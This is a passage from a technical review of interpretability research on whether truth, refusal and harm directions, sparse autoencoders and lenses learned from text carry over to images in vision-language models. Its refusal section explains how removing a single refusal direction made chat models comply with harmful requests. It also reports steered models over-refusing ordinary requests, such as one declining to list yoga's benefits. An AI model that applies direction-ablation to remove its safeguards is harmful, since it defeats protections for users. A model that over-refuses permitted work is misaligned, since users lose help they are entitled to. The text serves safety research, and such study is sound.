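2. Remove the pictures, keep the statements and labels, and score the probe again.
3. Compare the two scores. If the AUROC is 0.85 with the pictures and 0.82 without them, the words account for nearly all of the probe's success.

The wording classifier in *How High Is 0.6?* would be a weaker control here. It can detect that certain words go with certain labels, but it lacks background knowledge about objects such as bananas. The no-image control runs the model itself, so it also captures what the model can guess from its training. AUROC is the better score to compare because it doesn't depend on the threshold, which may be wrong once the image is removed.

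If the picture is removed, the model may process the statement differently, for example by preparing a reply that it can't see an image. A balanced test avoids this by showing each statement once with a picture that makes it true and once with a picture that makes it false. A probe that uses only the words must give both versions the same score, so it gets exactly one of them right, and its accuracy is 50% and its AUROC 0.5. Any result reliably above those levels must depend on the picture.

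### Detectors trained on image descriptions

Two methods for detecting hallucinated objects come closer to measuring truth about images, because their labels depend on what the image contains. Both use activations at words and learn from descriptions of images.

In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) had MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 describe photographs. For every object word, they saved the middle-layer activation (layer 16) at the token just before it, where the model is choosing the word. They labelled the object as hallucinated if the picture's reference description didn't mention it, so real objects that the reference left out also counted as hallucinated. They then trained a three-layer network on these activations, so their "truthful direction" is not a single vector that could be compared with Marks and Tegmark's θ.

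The network's overall error rate was above 20%, but its most confident flags were usually right. When Duan and colleagues set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of real objects, it caught just under 20% of invented ones. About 10% of the object words in MiniGPT-4's descriptions were invented, so in 1,000 object words the network would catch about 20 of the 100 invented objects and wrongly flag about 9 real ones.

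Transfer between models and datasets was poor at first. Duan and colleagues improved it by centring and rescaling each set of activations, finding the directions in which each set varies most, and aligning the two sets of directions. The method needs activations from the new model but no labels. After alignment, a detector trained on MiniGPT-4's descriptions of one photograph collection kept its low false-alarm rate on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of another.

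This is evidence that invented objects produce similar activation patterns in different vision-language models. It doesn't show transfer from text, because every activation comes from a model describing a picture. Trying the same alignment with true and false sentences from a text-only model as the training set would test that fairly directly.

In *TruthLens*, Wu, Lai and colleagues (2026) expected a vision-language model's word activations to carry signs of truthfulness, as they do in text-only models. They had three models caption 5,000 photographs and trained a linear classifier on the last-layer activations of words for real objects and words for objects the models had invented. On the held-out 20%, the classifier clearly separated the two kinds of words, while the probability the model gave each word separated them much less well.

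Wu and colleagues conclude that the output layer largely loses the distinction. Their comparison is uneven because it sets a classifier trained on labels against a single number that was not trained for that purpose. The scores of the other possible words might still contain the distinction.

To build the detector, Wu and colleagues then fine-tune the model on captions of 4,000 photographs so that, when it produces an object word, the probability of a rarely used special token shows whether the object is real. On photographs from MS-COCO, they report an AUROC more than 17% above the previous best method for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The training labels covered only 80 kinds of object, but the method also worked on a collection labelled with 365. This generalisation is useful, but both collections are photographs, and a detector that needs fine-tuning can't show that a direction in the text-only parent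 could already detect whether objects were real.

The no-image control, which runs each finished description through the model again without its picture, would show how much of each detector's score depends on the image. Models tend to invent objects that suit the scene, such as a knife beside a fork, so a reader who never saw the picture could guess which words are suspect.

### Contrast pairs that share a picture

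In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) label a model's replies by asking it the same question with and without its picture. If the two replies give the same answer in similar words, they label the reply to the picture a mirage, meaning that the model probably didn't need the picture. If the model says it can't answer when the picture is missing, they label the reply to the picture as grounded in the image. They leave out unclear cases.

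A probe trained on these labels could learn only which topics lead to mirages. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for questions where one phrasing produced a mirage and another didn't. Each resulting pair of replies has the same picture and nearly the same question. They trained probes at every layer of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, and the table gives accuracies for probes on the layers' main activations. A single-reply probe is a linear classifier that takes the activations from one reply as input, while a pair probe takes the difference between the two replies' activations.

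| Questions | Ovis: single reply (%) | Ovis: pair (%) | Qwen: single reply (%) | Qwen: pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology images) | 75.0 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| MMMU-Pro (college-level subjects) | 65.0 | 90.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
| MedXpertQA (medical reasoning) | 68.0 | 71.0 | 57.2 | 76.2 |
| All three | 72.2 | 91.8 | 61.2 | 77.4 |

The pair probes are much more accurate, but a monitor in use scores one reply at a time, so the single-reply figures are the relevant ones. For Qwen, they are not far above 50%. A classifier based on word counts in the replies did consistently worse than the probes trained on contrast pairs, so simple word choice is unlikely to explain the probes' accuracy, though subtler differences in how the replies read might.

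The design makes what the probes detect seem clearer than it is. The two members of a pair share a picture and differ only in how the question is phrased. The phrasing changes whether the model would answer without the picture, and the probe picks up some consequence of that change. The image encoder doesn't receive the question, so its output is the same for both members, which may be why Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal there. The labels are also indirect, because a model that would have guessed correctly without the picture may still have used it.

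Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages come in two forms, in which the model either answers from patterns in the text or behaves as if it had an image that isn't there. They base this on how much better the probes work on radiology questions, whose wording gives few clues.

The experiment doesn't train a probe on text and test it on images, but its labels would be useful for such a test. A researcher could score a text-trained truth probe separately on the replies labelled as mirages and on those that needed the picture. If the AUROC were high for the mirages and close to 0.5 for the rest, the probe would be detecting the model's guess.

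## Refusal and harm directions when the request arrives as an image

Safety-trained language models refuse typed requests for dangerous instructions. Developers usually add image input to these models with little further safety training, so refusals on images depend largely on what the model learned from text. Refusal is a practical test of transfer because a direction found with text that also worked on images would let developers strengthen refusal on images without collecting harmful pictures.

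### The refusal direction in text models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open text-only chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens that follow the user's instruction. They then kept the vector for each model that was most effective on a separate set of instructions.

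Adding the vector r to every token at the layer r was taken from made the models refuse harmless requests. With r added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

To remove the direction, Arditi and colleagues rescaled r to length one, written r̂, and subtracted each activation's own component along it:

h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

If the refusal direction r̂ is (1, 0), removing the component along it turns (3, 2) into (0, 2) and (−1, 5) into (0, 5), so every activation has a value of zero along r̂. Doing this at every layer and token made the models stop refusing many of the harmful requests they had previously refused.

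The vector can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separable harmfulness and refusal directions in text models. They read the harmfulness direction at the instruction and the refusal direction at the tokens after it, and found that a model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

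There may not be a single refusal direction either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions for safety refusals are more like one another than like those for refusing because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. "The refusal direction" is therefore ambiguous in a transfer experiment unless the experimenters specify which refusals it came from.

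### Refusal follows the words more than the picture

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested every combination of harmful and harmless text and images in ten vision-language models, and found that refusal depends mainly on the text. When the text was harmful, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time whether they saw a harmful picture, a blank one or none. When a harmless question came with a harmful picture, the models rarely refused, and the strictest, Qwen3-VL-2B, did so 42% of the time.

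Adding a picture to a harmful request can raise or lower the refusal rate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful requests without a picture and 76.9% with a harmful picture. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% without a picture and 88–99% with one, even if the picture was blank.

A low refusal rate on harmful pictures isn't always a failure, because some users, such as content moderators, need descriptions of them. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, asked 18 models to describe pictures of written instructions, some harmful and some harmless. Refusal rates on the harmful ones ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1. Ren and colleagues argue that the best reply describes the picture and warns about its content without passing on harmful details. By that standard, the best model, GPT-5-Nano, succeeded 12.9% of the time.

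### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Suppose that a model should refuse a request because of what is in the picture, and it complies. There are at least three possible reasons:

- It doesn't recognise the harm. Nothing in its activations separates this picture from a harmless one.
- It recognises the harm, but this doesn't activate the refusal direction. A probe could detect the harm, but the activation has no more of the refusal direction than it would for a harmless picture.
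- It activates the refusal direction, but pictures shift all the activations along it. Harmful pictures score higher than harmless ones, but both land on the same side of the boundary that separates refused texts from accepted ones.

These make different predictions about measurements that researchers already know how to make.

| Measurement on pictures | Harm not recognised | Recognised, refusal direction not activated | Activated but shifted |
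|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a harm probe trained on pictures | About 0.5 | High | High |
| AUROC of the text-derived refusal direction | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | High |
| Re-centring, then using the text boundary | No help | No help | Separates harmful from harmless |
| Adding the same amount of the refusal direction to every input | Harmful and harmless refused alike | Harmful and harmless refused alike | Harmful refused first |

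The probe in the first row needs harmful and harmless pictures that are otherwise alike, or it could succeed by detecting weapons, dark lighting or a style of photography. The choice of token also matters. If the probe worked on image tokens but not on the last token of the prompt, the model would have represented the harm without carrying that information to the last token, so it could not activate the refusal direction there.

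### Strengthening refusal on images with a text direction

The most direct test of transfer comes from D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. They computed a refusal direction for each of five vision-language models from 100 harmful and 100 harmless text instructions, reading the last token of the prompt. For each model, they kept only the harmful instructions it refused and the harmless ones it accepted. They then had the models caption 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe pictures. Without steering, the models refused at most 22.9% of the unsafe pictures.

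Their first method, tested on three of the models, strengthened whatever component of the direction was already there. With d for the refusal direction at length one,

h′ = h + α(h·d) d

so a component of c along d becomes (1 + α)c. In most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, which means that the text direction responds to something about harm in the pictures. But it also made them refuse many safe ones. At layer 10 of Gemma 3, they refused 96.4% of safe pictures.

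D'Incà and colleagues traced this to a shift in the activations. In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe pictures both had a large positive component along d, so strengthening that component pushed both towards refusal. They estimated the shift without harmful pictures by averaging the model's activations on 128 plain images in random colours, then subtracted that average from every input's activation. This is re-centring with the average over neutral images instead of real pictures. Eight coloured images worked almost as well as 128.

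Their full method, MARS, adds the direction only if the re-centred component along d is positive. It chooses the layer using text alone, and sets the size of the push to r, the distance from the re-centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted texts and one for refused texts. Once the component is positive, its size cancels out:

push = (r / c) × c d = r d

The method uses d first as a probe to select which inputs to steer, with the threshold set at the coloured images, and then as the steering vector for those inputs.

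These are the percentages of safe and unsafe pictures that each model refused to caption.

| Model | Unsteered: safe / unsafe | Without re-centring: safe / unsafe | MARS: safe / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
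| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

The effect of the shift is clearest in Molmo2, which refused nearly everything without re-centring. With re-centring, and using the same kind of text-derived direction, it refused 68.1% of unsafe pictures and 7.3% of safe ones. In the two Qwen models, re-centring mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, as moving a threshold does. In Gemma 3 it improved both refusal rates, probably because it also changes the strength of the steering. Without re-centring, Gemma 3's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell from 26.5% to 17.2%, which suggests that the steering was damaging its answers.

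The results are good evidence that a text-derived refusal direction carries information about harm in pictures. A few things limit what they show about transfer:

- D'Incà and colleagues compare MARS with other safety methods but not with random directions or with a refusal direction computed from pictures. There is no same-modality baseline from which to compute recovery.
- They compute the direction at the last token, which is a text token, and decide whether to push from the activation there. As with the vectors of Deng and colleagues, the test doesn't show that the direction means anything in the image tokens.
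- They count any refusal to caption an unsafe picture as a success, and detect refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry". Ren and colleagues would count many of those refusals as failures.

MARS also reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro, though accuracy barely changed in four other models. D'Incà and colleagues play down the drop, describing it as modest over-refusal.

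MARS raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal of unsafe pictures by 28.1 percentage points, even though the model refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text instructions and its direction therefore came from only 33 examples. On videos paired with harmless-sounding questions, refusal rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5, so a direction that works on pictures may do little on video in the same model.

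D'Incà and colleagues report that re-centring raises a separation score, the average cosine similarity between unsafe pictures and d minus the average for safe ones. This is weaker evidence than the refusal rates, because re-centring can raise the score without moving safe and unsafe pictures further apart along d. Suppose that d is (1, 0), a safe picture gives (4, 3), an unsafe one gives (5, 3), and the coloured images average (4.5, 3). The cosine similarities are 0.80 and 0.86, so the score is 0.06. After re-centring, the activations are (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), and the score is 2. The unsafe picture is 1 further along d than the safe one both before and after, but subtracting the shared part shortens the activations, which widens the gap between their cosine similarities.

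### Which way pictures shift the activations

A shift towards refusal explains why steering went wrong, but not why unsteered models refuse so few harmful images. If anything, it should make them refuse too often.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports a shift in the opposite direction. Adding a picture to a text input moved activations towards the safe side of a boundary derived from text, so that most inputs with pictures landed on that side whether or not they were harmful. This would directly explain weak refusal. The paper's method, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that makes inputs look safer and keeps the rest, which may contain information about the picture.

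The two findings may be compatible because they use different reference points. D'Incà and colleagues check whether an activation's component along d is above zero, while ShiftDC compares it with a boundary between harmful and harmless texts. Suppose accepted texts have an average component of 6 along the refusal direction and refused texts 10, which puts the boundary at 8. If safe pictures have a component of 4 and unsafe ones 5, all the pictures point towards refusal because their components are above zero, but the model would refuse none of them because they are below the boundary. Doubling every component would move the unsafe pictures to 10, the average for refused texts, and the safe ones to 8, on the boundary, so a slightly stronger push would cause over-refusal.

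These numbers are invented, and the studies use different models and perhaps different layers. But the idea is easy to check by plotting images and texts on the same axis without subtracting anything from either.

### Whether the model recognises the harm

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) finds that the activations for an image and for matching text are poorly aligned in the layers that trigger refusal in text, and concludes that those layers can't recognize the harm in the image. Adding the text's activations to the image's made the models considerably safer on toxic images, especially when done in those layers.

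That experiment fits all three explanations, though. The activations for harmful text encode the meaning of the harm, but they may also contain the refusal direction itself, and enough of it would overcome a shift. Adding activations for harmless text, or text activations with the refusal direction removed, would help show which part caused the effect.

*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) measured how similar Qwen2-VL's image tokens were to a set of directions built from words for unsafe things, and compared harmful inputs that the model refused with ones that it answered. The similarity started out about the same in both groups but faded in later layers for the inputs that the model answered, so the signs of harm seem to be present early on and then lost. Both groups contain images, so the modality gap is unlikely to explain the difference. But the comparison can't show whether the fading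 caused the model to answer, because by those layers the model may already have passed on the image tokens' information.

The MARS experiments provide evidence against a general failure to recognize harmful images. D'Incà and colleagues also tested SASA, an earlier method that trains a safety classifier on a model's activations, and included images in its training data. With SASA, InternVL3.5 refused 60.2% of unsafe pictures and 4.9% of safe ones, whereas the unsteered model refused 11.2% of the unsafe ones. The activations must therefore have contained information about harm that the model wasn't using to refuse. MARS, which used a refusal direction derived from text, led the same model to refuse 70.4% of unsafe pictures and 10.3% of safe ones, so at least some of that information lies along the refusal direction.

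That makes a shift the most likely of the three explanations for many pictures in InternVL3.5, but perhaps not for the roughly 30% of unsafe pictures that the model still captioned under MARS. The model may not have recognised the harm in those pictures, or the steering may have been too weak. The results for the other models are less clear. Gemma 3 didn't refuse more than half of the unsafe pictures under MARS, and it refused 71.1% of the safe ones under SASA, so the SASA result is poor evidence that the activations separate safe pictures from unsafe ones.

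Whether a model recognises harm in a picture can also depend on the question. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports refusal rates of 10% to 93%, depending on the model, for natural harmful images with a neutral template as the question. Models rarely refused when the same kind of image came with a harmless question. Refusal depends on the harm in the whole request, and a model may compute that harm only when the question asks it to act on the picture. If the question is harmless, the refusal direction should stay inactive however well the model recognises the harm in the picture. To show that recognition fails to activate refusal, researchers therefore need requests that a safe model would refuse once it had seen the picture.

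### Refusal for other reasons

Two 2026 studies used directions derived from image inputs to steer refusal on images. Neither concerns harm, but both help show what a refusal direction responds to.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, studied harmless questions that a picture can't answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. For InternVL3-2B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they computed a direction by averaging the activation at the last input token over questions the model had refused on its own, then subtracting the average over questions it had answered. They matched the two groups by question type. They chose one layer and one strength for each model on 250 separate questions, then kept the direction, layer and strength fixed.

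The frozen direction was tested on 900 new questions under seven conditions. One had no added instruction, and the other six placed one of three instructions about when to refuse either before or after the question. Steering raised refusal in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 20 of them. Telling the models to refuse when the image lacked enough evidence raised refusal more, by 19.4 to 45.2 points.

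In two of the seven conditions, Suresh and colleagues compared the real direction with two controls per model, one random direction and one computed after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels. The real direction produced 4.9 to 11.9 points more refusal than either control, and all 12 intervals excluded zero. The random direction lowered refusal by up to 3.6 points compared with no steering, so the real direction's gains over no steering in the same conditions were smaller, at 3.9 to 9.7 points. These results show that the direction matters in those two conditions, but testing one random direction per model can't show how much the effect varies across random directions.

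The steered models still described pictures when asked, with no refusals in 704 requests per model, and their accuracy on MMMU didn't change detectably. When steering turned an answer into a refusal, the model cited a lack of visual evidence in 42.6% to 81.6% of cases and almost never cited safety.

The direction comes from questions about pictures, so this is same-modality steering, but it suggests a useful control for tests of text safety directions. If a direction from harmful text also made models refuse unanswerable questions, it would be pushing towards refusal in general. If it had no effect on them, the cause might be the kind of refusal rather than the move from text to images.

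Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, wanted models to refuse whatever a developer rules out of scope. They tested this with school subjects, allowing some, such as biology, and ruling out the rest. They added a fixed refusal, such as "Sorry,", after out-of-scope questions, then subtracted the average activation without the refusal from the average with it. They trained a small network to shift the activations of out-of-scope questions in the resulting direction and leave the others alone. Across four models, human judges found that the steered models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of out-of-scope questions and at most 10.5% of allowed ones.

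Yang and colleagues write that vision contributes only weakly to refusal when steering acts on the later text tokens. They give this as their reason for adding a training objective, but don't measure it directly. The objective rewards the network when the change it makes points in the same direction as a change computed from images alone. In a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B using images with blank text, training without the objective notably lowered the refusal score.

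This shows that the objective helps when there is no text, but not how much images contribute when there is. In this task they probably contribute little, because the wording of a physics question usually indicates its subject. The supposedly visual reference also includes the effect of the refusal's words, because it is the activation for an out-of-scope image followed by the fixed refusal, minus the activation for an allowed image. Leaving out the refusal, or adding it to both sides, would isolate the effect of the image.

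### A dictionary of concepts in place of one direction

In *DACO* (CVPR 2026), Luo, Yang and colleagues steered with thousands of directions at once. For each of about 15,000 nouns from a dictionary database, they averaged the last-token activations over the 50 captioned photographs that matched it best and subtracted the average over 50 that matched it poorly. They used these vectors as the starting point for training a sparse autoencoder, and had another model rate the concepts as desirable or undesirable for safety.

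While the steered model writes its first 50 tokens, DACO uses the autoencoder to split each activation into dictionary entries. It removes the entries close to the undesirable concepts and adds a fixed amount of those close to the desirable ones. The safety scores below are average ratings from a second AI model, which scored each reply 1 if safe, 0.5 if controversial and 0 if unsafe.

| Model | Safety on MM-SafetyBench | Safety on JailBreakV-28K | MMMU accuracy (%) |
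|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.652 → 0.984 | 0.543 → 0.841 | 54.6 → 52.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.669 → 0.995 | 0.203 → 0.803 | 34.6 → 33.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.719 → 0.987 | 0.649 → 0.970 | 66.3 → 62.0 |

These gains are large compared with the loss of 1.5 to 4.3 points on MMMU. Steering raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on harmless requests that look risky only from 9% to 11%, while a safety prompt raised it to 22%.

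DACO's directions represent different things from the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues computed from requests that chat models tend to refuse. DACO does have a "refusal" concept, but its sample captions include "I am currently not speaking to you", so the vector represents people refusing things in captioned photographs. The gains therefore come from changing which subjects the model represents as it writes, which can make a reply safer without making it a refusal.

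The results don't test transfer, because every vector came from text and photographs together. Luo, Yang and colleagues argue that concepts taken from text alone lack real-world information that a multimodal model needs. Their main comparisons don't include a dictionary built from the captions alone, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from the photographs.

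## Reusing text-trained dictionaries, lenses and monitors on images

Luo, Yang and colleagues trained their dictionary on captioned photographs, but many researchers would rather reuse existing text dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes one such set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. Training them all took over 20% of the compute used for GPT-3. New dictionaries also need new labels. Kravets, Li and colleagues estimate in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that relabelling for Gemma 2 2B alone would take about half a million requests to a language model.

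The same question of reuse applies to lenses and activation monitors built on text. A lens translates an activation into words, and an activation monitor is a probe used to detect misuse of a deployed model.

### How well a text dictionary fits image tokens

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is the average squared distance between an activation h and the version that the dictionary rebuilds, SAE(h):

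error = mean of |h − SAE(h)|² over the image tokens

If a text-trained dictionary reconstructs image tokens as accurately as word tokens, using about as few entries, the image tokens probably consist of directions the model also uses for text. A large reconstruction error means the dictionary fails to capture part of the activation.

A feature can still be accurate when the error is large. Take the happy image from the two-number example, (5, 0.5), and a dictionary whose only direction is mood, (0, 1). The rebuilt activation is (0, 0.5), so the mood feature has exactly the right value, and the error of 25 comes entirely from the gap between text and images. Features can also be unreliable when the error is small, because entries can be active for reasons unrelated to their labels.

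In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) measured the dictionaries' error on image tokens and checked whether the feature labels matched the images. They connected CLIP to Gemma 2 2B with a single matrix, trained only that matrix, and applied the Gemma Scope dictionaries unchanged. Because the language model's weights stayed the same, any increase in error had to come from the image tokens. To check the labels, they took the three most active features in each picture, excluding those active on a large share of inputs, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture.

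The error, the number of active features and the rate of matching labels all levelled off around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the image tokens fitted the dictionaries poorly. Venhoff and colleagues plot the errors without listing values, so the main result is the layer where the measures level off.

Kravets and colleagues found the same fit at late layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B with the public Llama Scope dictionaries. In Llama, the error stayed high at every layer and few labels matched. The comparison doesn't establish whether the language model or its dictionaries caused the difference, but it shows that text dictionaries can't always be safely reused at late layers.

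They retrained the connector, adding the reconstruction error at the first five layers to the training loss. Image tokens then fitted the dictionaries from the first layer in both model families. With the image encoder DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, the rate of matching labels roughly tripled. Retraining took 200 to 290 GPU-hours, far less than training new dictionaries would, but it produces a different vision-language model. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, fell from 43.0% to 41.0% for Gemma 2 2B with CLIP and rose from 41.0% to 51.6% for Llama with DINOv2.

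Kravets and colleagues also tried to remove or replace an object in 100 photographs by adding or subtracting dictionary directions only at the image tokens that covered the object. An AI judge scored each new description 0 for failure, 1 for success with invented details, and 2 for success without them. These are the mean scores with Gemma 2 2B.

| Image encoder | Remove: ordinary connector | Remove: retrained | Replace: ordinary connector | Replace: retrained |
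|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Retraining made a large difference with DINOv2 but no meaningful difference with CLIP. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to where concepts activate in the image. After retraining, the image token that most activated a concept lay inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2 and 20% of the time with CLIP. Steering can therefore fail with CLIP, as it could in Chameleon, because the information is in other tokens.

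The low scores for ordinary connectors are weak evidence against text-derived directions, because the steering took place in the first three layers, where ordinary image tokens fit the dictionaries worst. Gan and colleagues' "red" vector, also from Gemma Scope, worked at layer 20 of an ordinary PaliGemma2. A fairer test of the ordinary connector would search the later layers too.

In most vision-language models, training on images also changes the language model, so a dictionary trained on the original model's text activations may no longer fit, even on text. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such dictionaries can adapt. The researchers continued training the Llama Scope dictionaries on activations from LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model built on Llama 3.1 8B, using 50,000 image-question pairs. They report the fraction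 of variance unexplained, which divides the reconstruction error by the variance of the activations, so activations with large norms don't inflate it.

| Dictionary's starting point | Tokens it learned from | Mean unexplained fraction | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Text | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Llama Scope | Images | 0.037 | 0.123 |
| Llama Scope | Both | 0.032 | 0.123 |
| Random | Both | 0.050 | 0.198 |

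Even after extra training, the unexplained fraction was about seven times as large on image tokens as on text. The unchanged dictionaries would presumably do worse. In the early layers, training on image tokens also turned the dictionary's directions far from the originals, so the old labels may no longer apply. For this reason, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapts its dictionaries on text tokens alone. Text tokens that follow an image also carry information about it, and they stay close to the original dictionary.

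Individual features can transfer without any of this. *Line of Sight* notes that dictionaries trained on a Claude model's text activations had features that also responded to images, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. These few striking examples are encouraging, but they don't show how the other features behave.

Gemma 3 is the obvious next model to test, because it accepts images without a custom-built connector and has public dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses these dictionaries to check whether feature labels hold across languages, scripts and rewordings, and the same design would work with images. Training a new dictionary is sometimes feasible. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trained its dictionaries on the image tokens of 50,000 images at one layer of Gemma 4 E2B.

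### Lenses that translate image tokens into words

The simplest lens reuses the model's own output layer. That layer has a list of weights for every word in the vocabulary, and the **logit lens** applies it to an activation from an earlier layer:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here W holds the output weights and norm is the normalisation step before the output. An **embedding lens** instead finds the words whose input vectors have the highest cosine similarity with h. Both lenses can compare an activation only with single vocabulary entries, and the logit lens works best near the end of the model.

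Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compare image tokens with words in context:

1. They run about 3 million captions of photographs through the language model and store the activations at their words, at eight layers.
2. They take the activation of an image token at any layer and find the five stored activations with the highest cosine similarity.
3. They return the matching words, with their captions. For a patch of a church tower, a match might be "clocks" in a caption about a tower.

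GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five words fitted the patch. Its judgements on 1,020 cases agreed with the researchers' at a Cohen's κ of 0.68. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

Results vary widely around the average, by both model and layer. In nine models that Krojer and colleagues built by training only a connector, the logit lens explained fewer than 25% of image tokens in the early layers, but 60–80% in the late layers of the models based on OLMo. Among off-the-shelf models, LatentLens explained 86% for Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Finding nothing with a logit lens in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the image tokens there are uninterpretable.

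The 68% is also generous, because one fitting word out of five is enough and the judge accepts words for things elsewhere in the picture. The stored words come from photo captions, which give LatentLens a more suitable vocabulary than the other two lenses have. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may influence the results, and that they haven't tested whether LatentLens's descriptions predict what the model does next.

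Some of the nine models used DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, and their image tokens were about as interpretable as those of the models built on CLIP. So a connector trained on captions could produce at least part of the first-layer alignment that Wybitul and colleagues found, even if the encoder never learned from text.

Image tokens at the input also resembled text activations from middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, more than those from early layers. This might explain why Venhoff and colleagues found a poor fit in the early layers. They compared image tokens at each layer with the text dictionary for that same layer, and a later layer's dictionary might fit better. Applying a layer-8 dictionary to image tokens at layer 1 would be an easy test. The same mismatch could affect steering, because researchers usually add a vector at the layer it came from. But cosine similarity ignores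 length, so a vector moved between layers might need a very different strength.

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) built a lens from the attention heads that read written words in images. They printed random words on photographs, asked four vision-language models to transcribe them, and scored each head by how strongly its output favoured the right word. Disabling the top-scoring 10% of heads left the models unable to transcribe. When they forced those heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing instead of a word, the model produced "feathers".

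An attention head multiplies the activation it attends to by fixed matrices before passing it on. Feucht and colleagues added up these matrices over the chosen heads to get one matrix L, and applied it before the logit lens:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Lh))

This lens gave sensible words from the first layer onwards, where the plain logit lens gave mostly noise. Its AUROC for detecting whether a photograph contained a given object was close to 1 at every layer, but it was much weaker at locating the object. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the average overlap between the tokens it picked out and the object's true location was 0.190, against 0.161 for the logit lens and 0.167 for a lens built from random heads. It did about as well as LatentLens on three models and scored 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where LatentLens performs poorly.

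The matrix also works in reverse, which makes it a way of transferring text directions to images. For a word with output weights u, Feucht and colleagues use an approximate inverse of L to find the direction v = L⁺u that the heads would turn into that word. To replace one concept with another, they change every image token:

h′ = h − λ v_old + αλ v_new, where λ = (h · v_old) / |v_old|²

The number λ measures how much of the old concept the token contains. Where the concept is absent, λ is close to zero and the token hardly changes, so the edit doesn't require marking the object's location. After one such edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant as an iPod resting on a plant stem. Over 256 pictures, these translated directions replaced concepts more effectively than the output weights u alone. A text direction that fails on image tokens may therefore still work once translated, though the experiments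 cover only single-word concepts in the Qwen3-VL models.

### Activation monitors

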